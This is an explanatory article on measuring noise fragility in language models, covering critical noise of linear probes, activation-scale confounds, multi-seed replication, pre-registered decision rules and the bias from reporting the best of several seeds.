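# Do differences in noise fragility between language models survive multi-seed replication and pre-registered decision rules?

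## Noise fragility, seeds and pre-registration: the terms of the question

Noise fragility is how little random noise it takes to make a language model, or a measurement made on it, fail. Researchers measure it by disturbing the model with increasing amounts of random noise until performance collapses. They then report that models that tolerate less noise are more fragile. Often they draw the noise only once, or train each model only once, so nobody knows whether the difference would appear again if the work were repeated.

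In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fine-tuned (trained a little further) two copies of OLMo-2 1B, a small, fully open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). One copy was trained on short moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the other on prose by Darwin. A simple classifier, using only the numbers each copy computed internally, then distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones with an accuracy of 0.75 for both copies. However, the mean critical noise, roughly the amount at which the classifier stops working, was 5.63 for the copy trained on moral statements and 6.94 for the copy trained on Darwin, with each figure coming from a single fine-tuning run.

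What would someone have to show before calling the first copy more fragile? Four questions follow.

1. Is the measure fair to both models? The same noise is a bigger disturbance to a model whose internal numbers are small. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), researchers found that one Ai2 model tolerated about 2.3 times as much noise as another. The ratio shrank to about 1.2 once they scaled the noise to the size of those numbers.
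2. What did the researchers repeat? A second fine-tuning run on the same text might give nearly the same figure or a very different one, and a single run cannot show which.
3. Was the rule for accepting a difference strict enough? The gap here is 1.31. If repeat runs on the same text often land 1.5 apart, that gap means little.
4. Did the researchers fix the rule before they saw the data? Anyone who already knows that the gap is 1.31 also knows that a required minimum of 1.0 will let it through and a minimum of 1.5 will not.

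### Weights, activations, checkpoints and families

Most language models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The text, represented as numbers, passes through a stack of layers (16 in OLMo-2 1B). Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes on the results. The weights are the stored numbers that govern this arithmetic. Training adjusts them, and they usually stay fixed afterwards. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters, which are mostly weights, and its architecture, the plan of how the layers work and connect.

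Activations are the numbers a model's layers compute as they process a particular text. "She greeted the woman" and "She betrayed the woman" produce different activations, but the weights are the same for both. Changing a weight therefore changes how the model processes every sentence, while changing an activation affects how it processes one sentence, at that layer and the layers after it.

Training proceeds in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves at some step. Ai2 released the Olmicro models, described in *Introducing Olmicro*, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints from five models, most of them 1,000 steps apart. Checkpoints let outsiders study how a model changed during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. Outsiders can also start their own experiments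 from a checkpoint, as Reblitz-Richardson did by fine-tuning both copies from the one at step 1,000, very early in the model's training.

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe. Ai2 describes the Olmicro family as models "trained with a consistent recipe across several sizes". Everyday usage is looser. The family in Ai2's *Olmo 3* includes base models, which have had pre-training only or little more, and versions trained further for reasoning or chat. OLMoE, one of the two models in the 2.3-fold comparison above, shares the OLMo name but has a different architecture, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. So a statement such as "OLMo is more fragile than Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family) is vague unless the writer names the models.

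### Three places to add noise

The first is the input text, where noise means typing errors, missing punctuation or words out of order. It is studied because real users type badly. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on requests of the sort people make to a voice assistant, with and without such errors. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 0.718, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they lowered that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, the study drew only one random set of errors, and a ratio of two losses can be very large simply because the smaller loss is close to zero. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares whole families, Google's Gemma with Qwen and OLMo, at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. All three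 did worse as soon as typos appeared, by an amount that depended heavily on the task.

Noise can also be added to the activations. It is usually Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so small disturbances are common and large ones rare. The curve's standard deviation, σ, sets the strength of the noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers added Gaussian noise to the outputs of components in every layer, for each token of a chosen sentence. Activation noise can also help detect hallucinations, the false answers that models give with apparent confidence. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) describes a method that asks a model the same question several times, with fresh noise in its activations each time, and measures how much the answers vary. Wide variation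 suggests that the model may be making the answer up.

The third place is the weights, where noise matters in practice because some experimental chips store weights as physical quantities and compute with them in place, which saves the energy of moving data. The devices are imperfect, so the weights in use differ slightly from the intended ones, and *ROMER* (2026) notes that accuracy falls steadily as the imperfection grows. A model that tolerates weight noise therefore suits such chips better. Measurements on a 16-chip cluster in *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) suggest that diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds, tolerate 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as models that write one token at a time.

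Researchers also use weight noise as a stand-in for other changes to a model. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses it alongside 4-bit quantization (storing each weight less precisely to save memory) because noise is not tied to any one way of deploying a model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) adds noise of a fixed size to models pre-trained on increasing amounts of text. The more text a model had seen, the more noise and fine-tuning each damaged its predictions.

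### Linear probes and critical noise

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text, without changing the model. Reblitz-Richardson's main probe uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Averaging the model's activations at a given layer over a sentence's tokens turns each sentence into a single list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, adds up the products, and classifies the sentence as moral or neutral depending on whether the total is high or low. Training on some of the pairs sets the coefficients, and the probe's accuracy is the share of sentences in the remaining pairs that it classifies correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

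High probe accuracy means that a simple classifier can extract the information from the model's internals, but the model itself may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this as one of the main difficulties of probing, since probes detect correlations rather than causes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a model.

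Accuracy's second weakness is that it can level off while the model is still learning, which is why Reblitz-Richardson turned to noise. In OLMo-2 1B, the probe's average accuracy climbs to about 0.95 within the first 4,000 steps and stays there for the next 32,000.

To find the critical noise, the researcher adds Gaussian noise to the activations of the test sentences and scores the trained probe again without retraining it. As the noise increases, it pushes more sentences across the line between "moral" and "neutral". The critical noise, σ*, is the smallest noise level at which accuracy falls below a threshold, which Reblitz-Richardson sets at 0.6. A low σ* indicates high fragility. The procedure gives one σ* per layer, and the 5.63 and 6.94 in the opening case are averages over all 16 layers.

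The two 0.75s, by contrast, are the accuracies of only the best layer in each copy. The copies may still differ at other layers, and a layer whose probe starts close to 0.6 has less far to fall. Equal accuracy at the best layer therefore doesn't guarantee that the copies start level at the others.

Reblitz-Richardson adds the noise to saved activations after the model has finished with them, so only the probe fails and the model's output never changes. *DeepSteer* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), the software toolkit that contains the test, nevertheless describes layers with high critical noise as having "robust, deeply embedded representations". The paper is more cautious and acknowledges that low critical noise can also result from small activations or unstable probe training, neither of which is much evidence of how firmly the model has learned anything.

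### Seeds, reruns and replications

Computers produce random numbers by a fixed procedure that starts from a single number, the seed. The sequence repeats exactly unless the seed changes. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), researchers imitated aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, by applying noise to the weights of randomly chosen units in a model, then asked it to name objects in pictures. They did this with 50 seeds, each of which determined both the units chosen and the exact noise applied.

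A fragility study usually has several sources of randomness, and "we used five seeds" tells a reader little without the source:

- the noise draw, meaning the particular random numbers that the researcher adds;
- the probe start, meaning the coefficients that the probe has before its training begins;
- the data split, which decides which sentences train the probe and which test it;
- the fine-tuning run, with its own order of text and its own random starting values;
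- the pre-training run, which begins from random weights and works through its text in a random order.

Even the choice of noise draw can matter. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* found that σ* for a single layer was unstable with one noise draw, and averaged over ten. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives an idea of how far two pre-training runs can drift apart. It took a checkpoint at a sensitive moment, changed the weights by about one part in 100,000, and continued training. After 200 steps the usual measure of progress had hardly changed, but the two runs' top predictions differed in 35.7% of cases and their benchmark answers in 16.2%.

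The computing required differs even more. Reblitz-Richardson repeated one set of probe measurements with three further seeds in about 50 minutes on a laptop. Pre-training the largest Olmicro model, which is still small by current standards, takes Ai2 about a week on 16 machines with eight processors each. Researchers therefore tend to vary the measurement seeds rather than the pre-training seeds.

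Rerunning an analysis means running the same code on the same data again, which catches errors in the code or the reporting. A rerun may not give exactly the same numbers. In the fine-tuning experiment, Reblitz-Richardson did not set the seed for the probe's initialization, so a rerun will match only to within the variation between seeds. Replicating a finding means repeating the study with new instances of whatever the finding is about, to see whether the result holds. For the two fine-tuned copies, that would require new fine-tuning runs on each text, which Reblitz-Richardson leaves to later work.

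A study can use several seeds without retraining the model. Reblitz-Richardson's laptop measurements used four seeds. Each seed fixed the data split, and the three added for the repeat also fixed the probe's initialization, which the original run had left unset. The model came from the same pre-training run every time. If the four results agree, they support a claim about that one model, but they don't show what would happen if Ai2 trained OLMo-2 1B again from scratch.

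### Decision rules and pre-registration

A decision rule specifies, before the verdict, which results will count as a difference. The four-seed measurements came with one. On a harder set of sentences, mean critical noise seemed to decrease between steps 7,000 and 30,000 of pre-training. Reblitz-Richardson would accept the decrease as real if it was at least 1.0 and larger than the standard deviation across seeds (how widely the four results scatter around their mean) at both checkpoints. The rule can't be applied to the two fine-tuned copies. Their gap of 1.31 exceeds the minimum, but each copy was run only once, so there is no standard deviation to compare it with.

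Pre-registered decision rules matter because a fragility study involves many choices. The researcher picks the accuracy threshold, the noise levels, the layers and the way to summarise the results. One could compare the fine-tuned copies by their average σ*, or by counting the layers where tolerance dips, which gives 10 of 16 for the moral statements and 7 of 16 for Darwin. Each choice is defensible, but a researcher who has already seen the results can, in good faith, come to favour the choices that produce a difference.

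Pre-registration remedies this by having the researcher record, before seeing the data, what to measure, how to analyse it and how to interpret each possible outcome, including those that would count against the claim. The record normally goes to a public registry that dates it, so others can check whether the rule came before the result. Reblitz-Richardson describes the four-seed rule as pre-registered, but the paper links to no dated record, so readers have to trust that the rule came first.

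## Measuring how much noise a model tolerates

### The critical-noise procedure

Reblitz-Richardson trains each layer's probe on clean activations, with the same settings for every layer, and then tests it at five noise strengths: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. With the threshold at 0.6, the layer's critical noise is

σ* = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} for which A(σ) < 0.6

A(σ) is the probe's accuracy under noise of standard deviation σ. If accuracy never falls below 0.6, the layer gets the top value, 10.

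For the main OLMo-2 1B results, Reblitz-Richardson later added noise levels 30 and 100 and averaged over ten noise draws. The example in the *DeepSteer* documentation still uses the five original levels, so anyone who copies it can't measure a tolerance above 10.

σ* also depends on where the noise is added. This procedure adds it to the list of numbers that the probe reads, which is already an average over the sentence's tokens. If a researcher instead added independent noise to every token before averaging, much of it would cancel out. For a 16-token sentence, the remaining noise would be a quarter as strong, so σ* would be about four times as high for the same model.

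### An exact formula for linear probes

Finding σ* for a linear probe doesn't require adding noise, because accuracy under noise follows from the probe's clean scores. The probe computes a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the list of coefficients and b a constant, and labels the sentence moral if the score is positive. A sentence's margin, m, is its score with the sign reversed for neutral sentences, so it is positive whenever the probe is right.

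Adding noise ε to the activations adds w·ε to the score. This is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients). The probe gets the sentence right unless this disturbance pushes the score past zero to the wrong side. The probability of a right answer is Φ(m/(σ‖w‖)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard Gaussian number falls below x. Expected accuracy is the average over the n test sentences:

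A(σ) = (1/n) × [Φ(m₁/(σ‖w‖)) + … + Φ(mₙ/(σ‖w‖))]

Suppose that all the margins are equal. Accuracy reaches 0.6 when Φ(m/(σ‖w‖)) = 0.6, and since Φ(0.2533) = 0.6,

σ* = m/(0.2533‖w‖) ≈ 3.95 m/‖w‖

The ratio m/‖w‖ is the sentence's distance from the boundary between "moral" and "neutral", so the critical noise σ* is about four times that distance. Real margins vary between sentences, but σ* still depends mostly on the average distance. For example, σ* is 7.83 if half the sentences lie at distance 1 and half at distance 3, compared with 7.89 if they all lie at distance 2.

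The formula shows why σ* can keep changing after accuracy has levelled off. Accuracy depends only on how many sentences are on the right side of the boundary. If every sentence is on the right side, at a distance of 0.5 in one model and 2 in another, both probes have an accuracy of 1.0, but σ* is 2.0 for the first model and 7.9 for the second.

Redundancy also raises σ*. If one activation in a layer is +1 for moral sentences and −1 for neutral ones, every sentence is at distance 1. If three more activations carry the same ±1 signal, a probe that weights all four equally has a margin of 4 and a coefficient length of 2, so the distance is 2 and σ* doubles. Reblitz-Richardson describes critical noise as sensitive to both margin and redundancy, and acknowledges that the measure can't separate the two.

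A closed-form estimate also removes the noise draw as a source of randomness. Suppose a probe has 80 test sentences and a true accuracy of 0.65 at some noise level. With a single draw, its measured accuracy would be below 0.6 roughly one time in seven. Reblitz-Richardson uses a closed-form estimator in a re-analysis of the fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2 1B, but the main results come from the grid.

Even with this formula, σ* depends on how the probe was trained. Two probes can classify the same sentences equally well with boundaries that run in different directions, so the distances to the boundary will differ, and so will σ*. Researchers who compare models should therefore train every probe the same way.

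### What the grid does to the numbers

If two layers have true critical noise of 2.9 and 3.1, accuracy at the first is already below 0.6 at noise level 3, so the researcher records 3. Accuracy at the second is still just above 0.6, so the researcher moves to the next level and records 10, which turns a 7% difference into a more than threefold one. Conversely, the researcher would record 10 for both of two layers with true values of 3.1 and 9.9. The grid also pushes values upwards. For sentences at distance 1.5, for example, the formula gives a σ* of 5.9 and the grid gives 10.

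Averaging over layers does not necessarily fix this. When one layer of 16 moves from 3 to 10, the model's mean rises by 7/16, or 0.44. The gap of 1.31 between the two fine-tuned copies equals three such moves. Assigning 3 to every layer with a dip in tolerance (10 layers in one copy, 7 in the other) and 10 to every other layer reproduces both published means exactly (5.63 and 6.94). Nobody can tell from those values whether the layers that differ do so by a few per cent or several-fold.

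The top value on the five-level grid is also censored, because 10 can mean either that accuracy failed somewhere between 3 and 10 or that it never failed. On the extended grid, the late layers of OLMo-2 1B have an average critical noise of 44.0 at step 10,000, but every one of them would have scored 10 on the five-level grid.

Raising the grid's ceiling helps, but the steps between levels also get wider. The published averages for step 10,000 match exactly if there are five late layers, four at 30 and one at 100. That single layer would contribute 6.25 of the model's overall mean of 18.44. Its true σ* could be anything above 30, and if it had been slightly below 30, the mean would have been 14.1. A researcher who must use a grid should therefore report how many layers reached the top, and should prefer the median to the mean because one extreme layer hardly affects the median.

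The minimum σ* is 0.1, the lowest noise level tested. If the probe's clean accuracy is already below 0.6, it will usually still be below 0.6 at that level, and the researcher records 0.1. This happened at step 0, before OLMo-2 1B had learned anything, when mean clean accuracy was 0.586 and the late layers had an average σ* of 0.1. Those layers contained almost nothing that noise could destroy, so their low σ* is not evidence that they were extremely fragile.

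Layers whose clean accuracy is a little above the threshold have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose all sentences lie at the same distance d from the boundary, some on the wrong side. By the formula, a probe that gets 95% of them right has a σ* of 3.54d, while one that gets 75% right has a σ* of only 1.91d. The second looks almost twice as fragile, although its sentences lie no closer to the boundary. One remedy is to compare only layers with similar clean accuracy, and another is to set the threshold halfway between each layer's clean accuracy and chance. In this example, accuracy falls to the halfway point at a noise level of 1.48d, whatever the clean accuracy.

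### The size of the activations

The activation-scale confound is a more serious problem, and a finer grid would not fix it. If every activation at some layer is multiplied by 3, a probe with coefficients one third as large computes the same scores, so its accuracy and margins stay the same. If the next layer divides its input by 3, the model's output also stays the same. But ‖w‖ is now a third of what it was, so σ* = 3.95 m/‖w‖ triples. It triples only because noise of a given size is now smaller relative to the activations, and the model distinguishes moral from neutral sentences no better than before.

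Reblitz-Richardson found that differences in activation size between layers account for most of what raw critical noise had seemed to show about OLMo-2 1B. The typical size of a layer's activations is their root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared activation. It grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is therefore nearly eight times as large as a typical activation in an early layer, but about equal to one in a late layer. The early layers would look fragile even if probes read all the layers equally well.

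To correct for this, Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations at each layer and checkpoint to an RMS of 1, then retrained the probes and added noise on the new scale. The results for the standard probe, which separates moral from neutral sentences, were as follows.

| Standard probe, OLMo-2 1B | Raw noise | RMS-normalized noise |
|---|---|---|
| Late-layer σ* divided by early-layer σ* | up to 14.7 | 1.8 to 3.1 |
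| Mean σ* at step 4,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Mean σ* at step 36,000 | 4.7 | 15.0 |

In raw units, late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones. After normalization, the ratio stayed near 2, and at 8 of the 37 checkpoints the layers no longer ranked in order of depth. Measured by raw σ*, the model also appeared to become about four times as fragile after accuracy levelled off, but normalized σ* was essentially flat.

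A normalized σ* of 15 means that the probe still works under noise many times larger than a typical activation. This is possible because the probe adds up a great many activations, so the noise partly cancels while the signal accumulates, as in the example with four activations.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends normalized noise for comparisons across layers and raw noise for comparisons within a layer, because the scale is then the same on both sides. Reblitz-Richardson also considers raw noise safe for comparing different checkpoints at the same layer and different architectures at matched layers.

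The paper's own figures contradict the claim about checkpoints. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, raw σ* fell in the early, middle and late layers. Dividing σ* by the size of each layer's activations removed the decline, so the activations must have shrunk during training.

Different architectures are even less likely to share an activation scale. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, the strongest raw noise under which a model still answered simple questions reliably ranged from 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B to 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B. We can't tell whether this reflects a 68-fold difference in robustness without knowing how large each model's activations are. Normalizing is safer unless someone has measured the activation RMS of both models and found it equal.

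### What normalization leaves uncorrected

Dividing by the RMS equalizes the overall size of the activations but doesn't change the shape of their covariance, meaning how much they vary in each direction and which of them vary together. An example with two activations per layer shows how this shape can affect σ*. In layer A, one activation is +1 for moral sentences and −1 for neutral ones, and the other switches between +1 and −1 for unrelated reasons. In layer B, the moral activation is ±0.2 and the unrelated one is ±1.4. Both layers have an RMS of 1, and a probe that reads only the moral activation classifies every sentence correctly in both, but σ* is 3.95 in layer A and 0.79 in layer B.

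The noise is equally strong in every direction, so a low level of it is enough to obscure a distinction that lies along a direction in which the activations vary little. This noise does more damage at layer B, but that doesn't necessarily mean layer B is more fragile, because a later layer could multiply the moral activation by 5 and recover the same signal. Raw noise is misleading for the same reason.

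The usual correction is whitening, which rescales the activations to vary equally in all directions before the researcher adds noise. Reblitz-Richardson mentions this control but has not run it, and so does not claim that the remaining twofold ratio between late and early layers reflects real robustness. Whitening also requires estimating how all of a layer's activations vary together. The standard probe's 240 sentence pairs are too few for that in OLMo-2 1B, where each layer has about 2,000 activations.

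### Measures that disturb the model itself

A claim about the model's behaviour needs noise that passes through the remaining layers and can alter the answer.

Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, did this with small image and speech classifiers. They were interested in energy-saving chips that compute imprecisely. They added noise to the output of one layer, let the network finish its computation, scored its final answers, and then moved the noise to the next layer. They also fitted a curve to the accuracies where a grid method would take the first level below a threshold:

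F(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min)/(1 + e^((σ − μ)/s))

Here a_max is the highest accuracy, a_min is the lowest (normally chance), and s sets how gradually accuracy falls. The midpoint, μ, is the noise level at which accuracy is halfway between a_max and a_min. Because the fit uses all the points, μ can lie between the tested levels, and its error estimate reflects the variation between training runs with different seeds. Using the halfway point also removes much of the problem of unequal clean accuracy.

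The method depends on accuracy falling in a single S-shaped curve, which it doesn't always do. Borras and colleagues also tested multiplicative noise, which multiplies each activation by a random number centred on 1. Some networks trained with this noise at one layer lost no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy even at σ = 10¹⁰, so there was no midpoint to report. These networks had apparently learned to encode information as "zero" or "not zero", and zero times any number is still zero. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced that layer's activations with two or three distinct values, which supports this explanation.

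Another approach measures how much noise it takes to change the model's answer for each input. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) runs one image through a classifier many times, adding fresh Gaussian noise after the activation function at every layer, and counts how often the classifier predicts each class. The image's escape noise is the smallest σ at which the classifier predicts its original class in no more than half of the runs. The method needs neither a probe nor the correct label. A typical picture of a horse kept its original class at σ = 0.2, while predictions for an atypical one had already begun to shift towards "bird" or "airplane".

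The output stops depending on the input only at noise levels above escape noise, although Reblitz-Richardson describes the two as the same. Ren and colleagues show that with enough noise, every image produces the same mix of predictions, which reflects the model's own biases. This matters when measuring task accuracy at very high noise, because a model that gives the same answer to every question scores the share of questions with that answer, which may be well above chance.

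Ren and colleagues also found that average escape noise fell steadily as they trained classifiers on data with more random labels, while noise in the inputs or weights showed no consistent pattern. During training, escape noise barely changed even as the classifier's confidence rose, so they conclude that the scale of the logits (the final scores for each class) does not drive it. This doesn't rule out the activation-scale confound, because larger activations in a hidden layer make a fixed amount of noise there less harmful, whereas multiplying all the final scores by the same number never changes which class scores highest. Their experiments also cover only image classifiers, so it is unclear how well escape noise works for language models.

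Multiplicative weight noise replaces each weight w with w(1 + ε), where ε is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Tripling all of a layer's weights also triples the noise, so larger weights give no advantage. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* uses this method because damage increases gradually with σ, whereas setting activations to zero tends to cause sudden failure. According to its supplement, another method might produce a different pattern of errors. The method is also gradual only up to a point, since about 16% of the disturbed weights change sign at σ = 1.

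Weight noise differs from activation noise in what counts as a trial. A researcher can draw new activation noise for every sentence, so lucky and unlucky draws largely balance out within one test set. A single draw of weight noise changes the model for all the sentences. Testing that altered model on a thousand sentences gives a precise estimate of its accuracy but still samples only one draw of weight noise.

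### Which measure suits which claim

The choice of measure can decide the result. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compared several kinds of disturbance by their effects on language models' outputs, activations and attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). The ranking of the disturbances depended on the measure and was only partly consistent across checkpoints. A researcher therefore needs to choose the measure that tests the claim.

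| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| A property is easier to read from one layer or model than from another | Critical noise of a linear probe, RMS-normalized and computed from the formula |
| A model depends heavily on what happens at a particular layer | Task accuracy with noise at that layer, as in the work of Borras and colleagues |
| A model's answers to certain inputs are insecure | Escape noise, as defined by Ren and colleagues |
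| A model will work on imprecise chips | Task accuracy under weight noise that imitates the chip's errors |

Raw units are right for some of these claims. If a chip adds a fixed physical amount of noise to every activation, a network with larger activations will make fewer errors. Networks can learn to exploit this. When Borras and colleagues trained an image classifier under additive noise with batch normalization, which rescales activations, its average weights grew to between 13 and 51 times the size they reached when the researchers capped them. That growth is an advantage when choosing a network for such a chip, but it would be the activation-scale confound when measuring how well a model distinguishes moral from neutral sentences.

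Claims about hardware also require adding noise to the right parts of the model. *Beyond Autoregression* adds it to the weights and biases that would sit on the analog chip. It leaves alone the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) and the final layer that scores possible next tokens, because both would stay on digital hardware. It also separates the accuracy gap that two models already have without noise from the extra loss that noise causes. If one model scores 5 points lower than another both with and without noise, the test has found no difference in fragility between them.

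## How one random seed can mislead

A measured σ* is the model's average over all possible seeds plus a deviation specific to the seed used. One run gives only the sum and can't show how large the deviation is, because the formula for a standard deviation divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero. Several researchers have added seeds to their earlier results and found those results wrong in different ways.

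### An unrepresentative draw

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed can reach the same accuracy and still make different mistakes. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) tested whether a remedy that takes little compute would make their mistakes more consistent. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a language model from Google, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In half the runs, they averaged the model's weights over the later passes through the training data. They then measured how much the runs agreed in their mistakes using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when runs agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

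They began with five fine-tuning seeds but excluded Seed 0 because its accuracy was only 90.8%, against about 95% for the others. In the remaining four, weight averaging raised kappa from 0.227 to 0.360, a gain of 0.134. After they trained five more seeds, the gain over all nine, still excluding Seed 0, was 0.023 (from 0.388 to 0.411), about a sixth of the original gain.

Most of the shrinkage came from the runs without averaging. Their kappa rose by 0.16 when the new seeds were added, compared with only 0.05 for the averaged runs. The first four runs without averaging happened to disagree unusually often, which made averaging look effective. Khurana and colleagues suggest that the first seeds may have produced models with unusually similar weights, but this is hard to reconcile with such low agreement between them.

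A study can use several seeds and still have only one draw of the outcome it reports. The first analysis used four seeds, but kappa describes a whole set of runs, so the four runs gave a single value for the gain and no indication of its error.

The treatment of Seed 0 also mattered. With that seed included, the gain barely changed, from 0.041 for the first five seeds to 0.040 for all ten. There were good reasons to drop this outlier, because its accuracy was far below the 94.9% that ALBERT's developers report and none of the five new seeds scored nearly as low. But one bad run in ten also shows that results from fine-tuning ALBERT can depend heavily on the seed. Based on the published accuracies, the seed SD without averaging is 0.3 percentage points if Seed 0 is excluded and 1.2 if it is included. Anyone who had trained only with Seed 0 would have underestimated the model's accuracy by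 nearly four percentage points.

### A threshold that magnifies small variation

Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know when OLMo-2 1B begins to encode moral meaning that depends on context. The paired test sentences share a verb and differ in a milder word, as in "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". The onset is the first checkpoint at which a probe's accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reaches 0.70. It came at step 4,000 under two data splits and at step 7,000 under two others. The average of the four accuracy curves crosses 0.70 at step 5,000, which is not the onset under any of the splits.

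The accuracies themselves varied little, with a mean of 0.709 and an SD of 0.025 at step 5,000. But accuracy on these sentences rises slowly, and the error in an onset is roughly the error in accuracy divided by the rate at which accuracy is rising. If accuracy gains 0.01 per 1,000 steps, a split that scores 0.025 too low will reach the threshold 2,500 steps late. Accuracy on the standard probe rises from 0.586 to 0.731 in the first 1,000 steps. At that rate, the same error would shift the onset by about 170 steps, much less than the distance between checkpoints.

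This affects the paper's account of the order in which the model learns. Reblitz-Richardson places the onset for context-dependent moral meaning before the onset for syntax, at step 6,000, but it comes after syntax in two of the four splits. The syntax curve rises about as gradually and comes from a single split, so its onset might also move by thousands of steps. Reblitz-Richardson wisely treats the order as descriptive and rests the main claim on other tests.

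Critical noise, σ*, is also a threshold measure, so a small error in accuracy can shift it substantially. If every test sentence lies at distance d from the probe's boundary, true accuracy falls to 0.6 at σ = 3.95d. If a split scores 0.025 too low at every noise level, its measured accuracy reaches 0.6 when the true accuracy is still 0.625, at σ = 3.14d, which lowers σ* by about a fifth. If it scores 0.025 too high, measured accuracy reaches 0.6 at σ = 5.29d, which raises σ* by about a third.

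The error is this large because the accuracy curve flattens near chance, and the 0.6 threshold is close to chance. With a threshold of 0.75, the same errors would move σ* by only 11% down or 13% up. A researcher who can choose the threshold should therefore set it where accuracy falls steeply.

### An extreme value taken as exact

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge social bias in text. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how badly typed text affects these judges' verdicts. One of their items describes two employees on a double shift, one exhausted by noon, and asks who lacked stamina. The judge reads a response to the question and decides whether it favours one person, the other or neither. The researchers added noise to 3,822 responses in the form of typos, informal spellings and missing punctuation. They counted a fabrication when the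 noise changed a verdict from neutral to favouring one person, and an erasure when it did the reverse.

With all three kinds of noise at a realistic level, Llama-3.1-8B, the most fragile of the four judges, produced 288 fabrications and no erasures, so the ratio of fabrications to erasures was infinite. Ryu and colleagues then redrew the noise with three other seeds. The judge always gives its most probable answer, so the noise draw was the only source of randomness.

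| Noise seed | Fabrications | Erasures | Ratio | Fabrications as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (default) | 288 | 0 | infinite | 100% |
| 100 | 253 | 3 | 84 | 98.8% |
| 200 | 272 | 4 | 68 | 98.6% |
| 300 | 288 | 3 | 96 | 99.0% |

The finding that fabrications outnumber erasures is secure. It also held when the researchers grouped the responses by question. With the default seed, fabrications outnumbered erasures in 41 of the 42 questions and equaled them in the other. The ratio was infinite only because the default seed happened to produce no erasures. Four runs produced ten erasures, an average of 2.5 per run, and if erasures occur independently at that rate, about one run in 12 will have none.

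The paper's headline ratio of up to 120 is less certain than the table might suggest, because it comes from a different condition, typos alone, which Ryu and colleagues ran with one noise seed. In that condition, the same judge produced 240 fabrications and 2 erasures. At the usual 95% level, two erasures are consistent with a long-run average between about 0.24 and 7.2, so the ratio could be as low as 33 or close to 1,000.

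Any ratio with a tiny denominator has this problem, including the nearly ninefold gap in typo losses between the two Qwen models. Reporting the two counts avoids it, and so does reporting the share in the table's last column, which varies by less than two percentage points across the four seeds.

### Choosing the best of several seeds

Running more seeds doesn't help if the researcher reports only the best one. Suppose that results follow a bell curve, and measure each one by its distance from the true mean in seed SDs. The chance that all five of five results fall below x is Φ(x)⁵. The probability density of the highest is the derivative of this, 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. Its average is

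E[highest of 5] = ∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

The best of five seeds overstates the true mean by 1.16 seed SDs on average, and it lies above the true mean 31 times out of 32. The bias grows with the number of seeds tried, from 0.56 SDs for the better of two to 0.85 for the best of three and 1.54 for the best of ten. Picking the lowest σ* to show that a model is fragile understates its tolerance by the same amounts.

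These biases are large enough to produce a false finding. On the context-dependent sentences, mean critical noise at step 5,000 had a standard deviation of 0.95 across seeds. The best of five such results would exceed the true mean by 1.1 on average. That is more than the minimum difference of 1.0 that Reblitz-Richardson required, so comparing one checkpoint's best of five with another's average over all seeds could show a difference even if both tolerate noise equally well.

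Taking the best seed for both models removes the bias only if both have the same seed SD and the same number of seeds. Otherwise the more variable model gains an advantage. Choosing the seed by another outcome, such as clean accuracy, still biases σ* if that outcome is correlated with σ*. With a correlation of 0.5, picking the most accurate of five seeds shifts σ* by about 0.58 SDs.

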